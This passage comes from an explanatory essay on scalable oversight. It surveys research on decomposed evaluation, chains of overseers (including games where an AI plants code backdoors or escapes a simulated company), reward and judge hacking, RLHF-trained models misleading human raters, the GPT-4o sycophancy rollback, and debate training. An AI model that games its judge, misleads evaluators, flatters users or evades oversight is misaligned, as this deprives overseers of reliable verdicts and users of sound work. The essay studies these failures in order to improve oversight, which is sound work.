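For a 95% chance that every answer is right, each would have to be right about 99.95% of the time. Repeated division requires even higher accuracy. Splitting each question into ten at three successive levels produces 1,000 answers at the bottom, and even at 99.9% accuracy, the chance that all of them are right is again about 37%.

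Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the puzzle with repeated rules. On problems that needed one more level of division, the team was slightly less accurate than X was on the level below, because the team needed several correct answers from X.

If three copies answer each of the 100 questions and the majority decides, the accuracy of each part rises from 99% to 99.97%, and the chance that all parts are right rises from 37% to 97%. These figures assume that the copies make independent mistakes. The gain shrinks if they share mistakes, as it does with panels of LLM judges.

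Conflicting answers can also be a warning. In the puzzle experiments, H returned a question mark whenever the answers to the smaller questions were inconsistent or inconclusive, so some errors led to no answer instead of a wrong one. Similarly, a reviewer who can't reach a judgment has a reason to call a specialist.

### When targeted checks are enough

A reviewer may not need to check every part. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a language model makes a claim and a person questions it one detail at a time. The person accepts the claim after enough checks have passed, but rejects it as soon as a check fails or time runs out.

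For each round, the analysis needs a limit on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim and a limit on how often the reviewer performs the check incorrectly. Suppose these limits are 50% and 2%. A false claim can then get through a round at most 52% of the time. A true claim also needs an adequate answer from the model to get through. If the model gives one 99% of the time, a true claim gets through at least 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.98).

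| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3% | 89% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 79% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 62% |

Each extra check helps catch bad claims but adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a good one. It also leaves the reviewer less time and attention for the other checks, so the error rate may not stay at 2%. Zhang and colleagues work out which numbers of checks keep both kinds of error within set limits. For some tasks, there may be no such number.

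Much depends on how likely a single check is to expose a fault. Freivalds' test, for example, checks whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. It multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. Even if only one entry in the answer is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. In an example with assumed levels of mental effort, five such checks met both error limits, while doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not.

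Spot checks are much weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a conference schedule with J requirements, checking one at random exposes a conflict with a probability of at least 1/J. If a patch allowed 1,000 orders of events and only one lost a booking, the reviewer would need about 4,600 random checks for a 99% chance of finding it. A model could direct him to that order, and one check would then be enough to reject the patch. But if the model directed him only to safe orders, the passed checks would be no evidence that the patch was good. The guarantee therefore requires a bound that holds whatever strategy the model uses.

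Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure only with language models in both roles. The answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. Since no people took part, the simulations provide no estimate of how often a human reviewer would get a check wrong.

### When quality doesn't divide

Suppose a model summarises a novel chapter by chapter and a different person checks each chapter's summary. Every summary may be accurate, yet together they could miss that the narrator has been lying, because a detail in the second chapter matters only once the reader knows the last. The person who checked the second chapter had no reason to object if the summary left that detail out.

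The clinic's patch has the same problem if the reviewer divides it by line. One copy correctly confirms that the read works and another that the write works, but the fault occurs between the read and the write, when runs overlap. Dividing the evaluation by possible orders of events would reveal the fault, but the reviewer would think of doing so only if his ontology already included overlapping runs. Whether a task can be divided usefully therefore depends partly on the concepts of the person dividing it.

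Other qualities are harder to judge part by part. Each function in a program may be easy to read while the program as a whole is hard to follow, and a series of good paragraphs may not make a persuasive essay. A person can still judge these qualities by looking at the whole, but only if it is small enough to take in.

Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Christiano and colleagues argue that a trained model could learn to treat a problem as a whole even if its teachers had divided it. However, the model would learn from its teachers' combined verdicts, so its training would leave out any quality that those verdicts missed.

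### Sharing the work of rating

Researchers have tested simpler forms of assistance than the full training cycle. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2022 study found that critiques written by a model help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. In 2024, CriticGPT, a model that writes such critiques, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

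Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, looked for a way to combine human and AI raters that would work better than either alone. They used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models that careful human raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web for evidence on each claim, quoted what it found and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with this verdict.

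The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 online workers in the first experiment were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5% and the workers' majority verdicts were 71.3% accurate. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI rater's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

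Overall accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when workers on the difficult sentences could see the AI rater's search results and selected evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. This implies that the workers were right about roughly 85% of the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI rater's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too heavily. This suggests that an assistant should give a person the parts of an evaluation and let them combine those parts into a verdict, at least where the assistant is often wrong.

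The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold from those that worked best on the same sentences. As the workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A clinic that adopted such a system would have to keep measuring whether it still worked. Since careful human raters supplied the correct labels, the study can't show whether a combined team would catch errors that careful people miss.

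### Chains of overseers

The model in an amplified team will eventually be much more capable than the person, so people may have to rely on a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified team also inspects the model whenever its training target changes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely such a chain is to succeed.

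They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and give each side an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues measured how these ratings change with a model's general ability. As the measure of general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. A chain succeeds only if every link holds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link.

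Adding a link makes each step smaller but creates another place where oversight can fail. Whether the extra link is worthwhile depends on how well the overseer does against an equally capable opponent. The table shows two invented games. In each, the overseer and the opponent gain one rating point for each point of general ability, and the final opponent is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

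| Links in the chain | Overseer leads an equally capable opponent by 400 points | Overseer has no lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

In the first game, two links are best. In the second, every added link makes things worse, in line with a result that Engels and colleagues prove. A chain can only extend an advantage that the overseer already has.

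For a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of links, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in four games:

| Game | What the overseer had to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

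Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is almost no better than guessing, because a judge who picked sides at random would succeed half the time. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

The backdoor game is the closest to the clinic's case, because the malicious program had to pass the original tests and still go wrong on a chosen input. More capable models won more often as attackers, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. Even the strongest attackers did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, which is hard to reconcile with an estimated 10% chance of successful oversight. That estimate comes from extending straight lines fitted to the ratings, so it may reflect the choice of fit more than how well code review works.

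Engels and colleagues played each game as a single step and calculated the chains from the results. They note that the steps in a real chain may depend on one another, which could make errors either compound or shrink. Compounding seems likely for a fault like the clinic's. If the first overseer approves a model that ignores simultaneous users, that model then helps check the next one and is unlikely to notice the same fault.

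## Repeated training on verdicts: when approval rises and quality does not

In a chain of overseers, an early mistake matters because it affects what later overseers see. Repeated training can have the same effect with a single judge. Each round of training favours outputs like those he scored highly, so his next batch contains more of whatever he approved before, including what he approved by mistake.

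Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises but quality doesn't, or *judge hacking* when the reward is a judge's verdict. Neither term implies that the model intends to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned approval, and a model can write faulty patches that look sound without internally representing them as faulty.

### How a few wrong approvals become many

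Suppose a coding model writes three kinds of patch for the clinic. Half are sound but long, and the reviewer approves 60% of them. Another 48% have obvious faults, and he approves 5% of those. The remaining 2% are short and tidy but lose a booking when two people save at once, and he approves 90% of those. After each round, developers train the model to imitate the approved patches, so each kind's share of the next round equals its share of the approvals.

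| Rounds of training | Patches that are sound | Patches the reviewer approves | Bad patches he approves, as a share of all bad patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 34% | 8% |
| 1 | 88% | 58% | 41% |
| 2 | 91% | 62% | 84% |
| 5 | 77% | 67% | 90% |
| 10 | 30% | 81% | 90% |
| 15 | 5% | 88% | 90% |

The reviewer applies the same standards throughout. Training helps at first because it removes the obvious faults. But each round also multiplies the ratio of patches with hidden faults to sound patches by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), and after ten rounds most patches have a hidden fault. The approval rate rises the whole time, so a developer who tracks only approval would think the patches were steadily improving.

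Measuring the reviewer's accuracy before training would not have revealed the problem. He is right about 76% of the patches in the first batch and about 13% of those produced after 15 rounds. A judge's agreement rate is measured on a particular set of outputs, and training replaces that set.

Real training changes a model more gradually than this, and quality declines only if the judge approves some kind of bad output more often than good outputs. If the reviewer approved 50% of the patches with hidden faults instead of 90%, those patches would slowly disappear.

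### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall. Because human verdicts are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of outputs labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised a language model against one of the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, an effect they called *overoptimisation*.

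They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. One way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, where the model writes n outputs and the proxy picks its favourite. For this method the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

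For reinforcement learning, the curve is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. Choosing from more outputs lowers the gold-standard score, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

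Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early, so it didn't raise the gold score reached at a given distance.

Random mistakes can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An output that the proxy places 4 points above average is then 2 points better on average. Half of the gain in proxy score is noise, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must be of a different kind, for instance because the proxy consistently overrates a certain type of output, as the clinic's reviewer does.

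The same problem occurs when a language model is trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model to score outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which uses GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, reports that these direct methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. How far training can safely go should also depend on how many human comparisons it started from, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tries to derive that relationship mathematically.

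### When people are the judges

Gao's curves describe one model misjudging what another would prefer. If people noticed the faults that the proxy missed, they could reject the outputs and little harm would follow. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people would notice. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

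| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

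Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so they weren't being lazy. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how typical these results are. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models hadn't seen the stories at all. Under these conditions, training could hardly improve the answers' accuracy, though it could make the arguments more convincing.

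Chandna and colleagues repeated the first setting in the table with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, the reward hacking was still absent, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

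The critique acknowledges that the general risk remains. But the figures in the table shouldn't serve as estimates of what ordinary human feedback does. They are better treated as an example of what can happen when the reward can't detect correctness, as is also the case at the clinic.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please people. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

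The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply at the time, so a person who gets encouragement for a bad plan may give one long before the plan fails.

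The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small user tests found a problem. Some expert testers were concerned about the model's manner, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. If the user tests also measured how much people liked the replies, they had the same weakness as the new reward. OpenAI made several changes at once, and the chatbot's memory feature made the sycophancy worse, so it's unclear from this case how much the thumbs-up ratings alone contributed.

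### Training with a critic

In most of the debate experiments described earlier, judges read arguments from models that hadn't been trained on the judges' verdicts. Such training might make critics better at finding faults, or better at fooling the judge. An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that it made judges more accurate, but on questions about a story that the judge could read only in quotations chosen by the debaters.

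Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did not handicap the judge in this way. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an LLM judge supplies the reward. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept unchanged during training. It could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

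In the basic version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge gave eight separate verdicts, and the model's reward was the share in favour. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, writing a short criticism for the judge to read alongside the solution. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a third version, the researchers rewarded the model for matching the known answers, to see how much it could learn from perfect verdicts.

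| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had a higher peak than the judge alone, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The comparison uses three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the known answers.

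They consider the third column more important than the second. A developer with known answers could stop training at the peak, but wouldn't need an LLM judge. Without known answers, nobody can tell when the peak has passed, so a method that stays near its peak is more valuable than the two-point difference indicates.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of those and 6 of the wrong ones scores 0.74. If it later accepts 69 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 89% to 75%, but its coefficient falls to 0.33. With the judge alone, the coefficient declined steadily as the solver learned to write text that influenced the judge without improving the mathematics. The judge's written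 assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the coefficient stayed high for much longer.

The team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it easier to exploit. With this judge, letting the solver reply to the critic improved accuracy further, bringing it close to what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critic alone. Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster exploitation, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper.

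The critic was also a risk. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for lengthy text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy then collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default, although a limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault.

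Even with the limits, by late in training the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. In a separate experiment, a critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. At the clinic, a critic might find the lost booking and still fail to get the patch rejected.

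### Better solutions from a less reliable judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with a different outcome. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model proposed and criticised solutions to mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged them. The solutions became more accurate during training. With this judge, debate did better than training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, but worse than training on the known answers. In the longer form of debate, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps.

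This time the judge erred by rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. The solver could still improve because the training method compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still get a higher average reward than wrong ones, so training still favours them.

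Quality can therefore rise while the judge's verdicts become less accurate. A developer who wants only the trained solver might accept this, because the critic and the judge are not used after training. But if a clinic also used the judge to approve patches, it would reject most of the good ones.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and has the last word. Kenton's main experiment had the same two rules, but its judge stayed reliable for longer, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and that a tight limit on its reasoning had artificially weakened it. Kenton's word limits on the critic may also matter. Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration because they come from a single random seed. No experiment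 has yet varied these differences one at a time.

Some evidence also comes from selecting among outputs, a substitute for training that takes less compute. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, a judge picked the best of up to 20 solutions to each of 10 programming problems. Picking from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but strengthening the critic by the same method brought no statistically significant gain.

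### Whether a better judge or a wider lead gives protection

In Engels and colleagues' model of oversight, success depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. If judge hacking works the same way, a mediocre judge should be safe enough with a much weaker model. Or the judge's own accuracy may matter most, whatever model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level mathematics problems against a range of frozen judges.

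The smaller model had these results with five of the judges:

| Judge (parameters) | Wrong answers the judge accepted, before training | Late in training | Model's accuracy on new problems, before training | After 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
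| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |

All these judges rejected most wrong answers at first, but only one still did so late in training. The wrong answers they accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistaken set-up or an arithmetic error. Accuracy on new problems did not clearly improve in any of Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge. When rewarded for matching the true answers instead, the larger model gained about 5 percentage points, so the judges probably held it back. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then.

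Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training ended up accepting fewer wrong ones. The rank correlation between that ability and how deeply training fooled them was −0.69. Within each model family, larger judges were also fooled less, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely, as the last three rows show.

The gap explanation accounted poorly for speed in two planned comparisons. In one, the judge with the greater lead over its model failed 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations, though, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations for either speed or depth. A blind test of ways to predict a judge's weakness was also inconclusive. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker. Wang is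 the sole author and discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. Until others repeat the work with larger models, it gives only modest support for improving the judge's accuracy instead of relying on its lead.

A stronger judge can also hide the problem from the people checking for it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with a separate, stronger judge. That would normally count as independent confirmation, but the models got those scores by learning to write outputs that misled LLM judges, and the same strategies worked on a widely used benchmark. As with panels of similar judges, a second verdict adds little if both judges share the weakness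 the model has learned to exploit.

### When people move towards the model

So far only the model has changed, but people who work with a model every day may change too. In the earlier notation, the reviewer's verdict is g(r(x)), and reading hundreds of the model's patches could alter both r, how he represents a patch, and g, how he judges it. His agreement with the model would then rise even if the model had not improved.

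Glickman and Sharot studied this kind of influence in experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). In one experiment, 50 participants briefly saw groups of 12 faces and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The groups were evenly balanced, but participants answered "sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified groups as sad about 65% of the time.

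Training a network to predict biased answers can reward it for exaggerating the bias. If it could learn nothing from the faces, it would be most accurate if it answered "sad" every time, which would match 53% of the labels. The harder a task is to learn, the more a network can gain by relying on the bias.

New participants then did the same task, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time, compared with about 11% for people who saw another person's answers. Their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% beforehand to about 56%, a bias about twice the original three points.

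People's readiness to move towards a model's judgments can help them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judging the direction of moving dots became more accurate when they worked with an accurate algorithm. But agreement rises whether people are learning from an accurate model or drifting towards a wrong one, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two. The experiments also ran the loop only once, and forming a quick impression of twelve faces is very different from reviewing code.

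The experiments by Recchia, Jain and their colleagues described earlier point in a similar direction for harder judgments, though neither tested repeated training.

Suppose the clinic's reviewer and an LLM judge agreed on 70% of patches last year and agree on 90% now. To find out which of them changed, the clinic could ask the reviewer to re-rate some of last year's patches without seeing his old verdicts. If he now approves patches he used to reject, his standards have changed. Whether they have improved depends on how those patches behaved in use, which the clinic may know by now.

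### Fresh verdicts or a frozen judge

Developers can respond to judge hacking by repeatedly retraining the judge on human verdicts on the model's latest outputs. In the example with three kinds of patch, suppose a specialist tests a sample after the fifth round, and the updated judge approves only 10% of the patches with hidden faults. Those patches fall from 23% of the model's output to 5% in the next round and to below 1% in the round after that.

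This works because the specialist can detect the fault. The original reviewer would only repeat his mistake if asked again. Wen and colleagues distinguish the reward used in training, the verdict a person would give and the verdict experts would give with unlimited time. New ratings from ordinary reviewers can close the gap between the reward and the person's verdict, but not the gap between that verdict and the experts'.

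Updates also cost money. In Gao's experiments, a reward model needed about 2,000 comparisons before it did much better than chance. An existing judge may need fewer to correct one weakness, but the developers have to notice the weakness first. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working longer than updating as models improve, because the critic improves along with the solver while human raters don't. They didn't compare the two methods directly. Developers could also combine them, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* calls for developers to keep strengthening judges by adding new adversarial examples, revising instructions and using several judges at once.

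Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. But a frozen judge has one advantage over an updated one, because its standards can't drift. If reviewers' standards have gradually moved towards the model's, an updated judge will learn the new standards and agree closely with the reviewers despite the shift. Running an old copy of the judge on the same outputs would expose the change. It wouldn't settle which standard is better, and to test the booking patch, the clinic would still need to have two people press "save" at the same moment.
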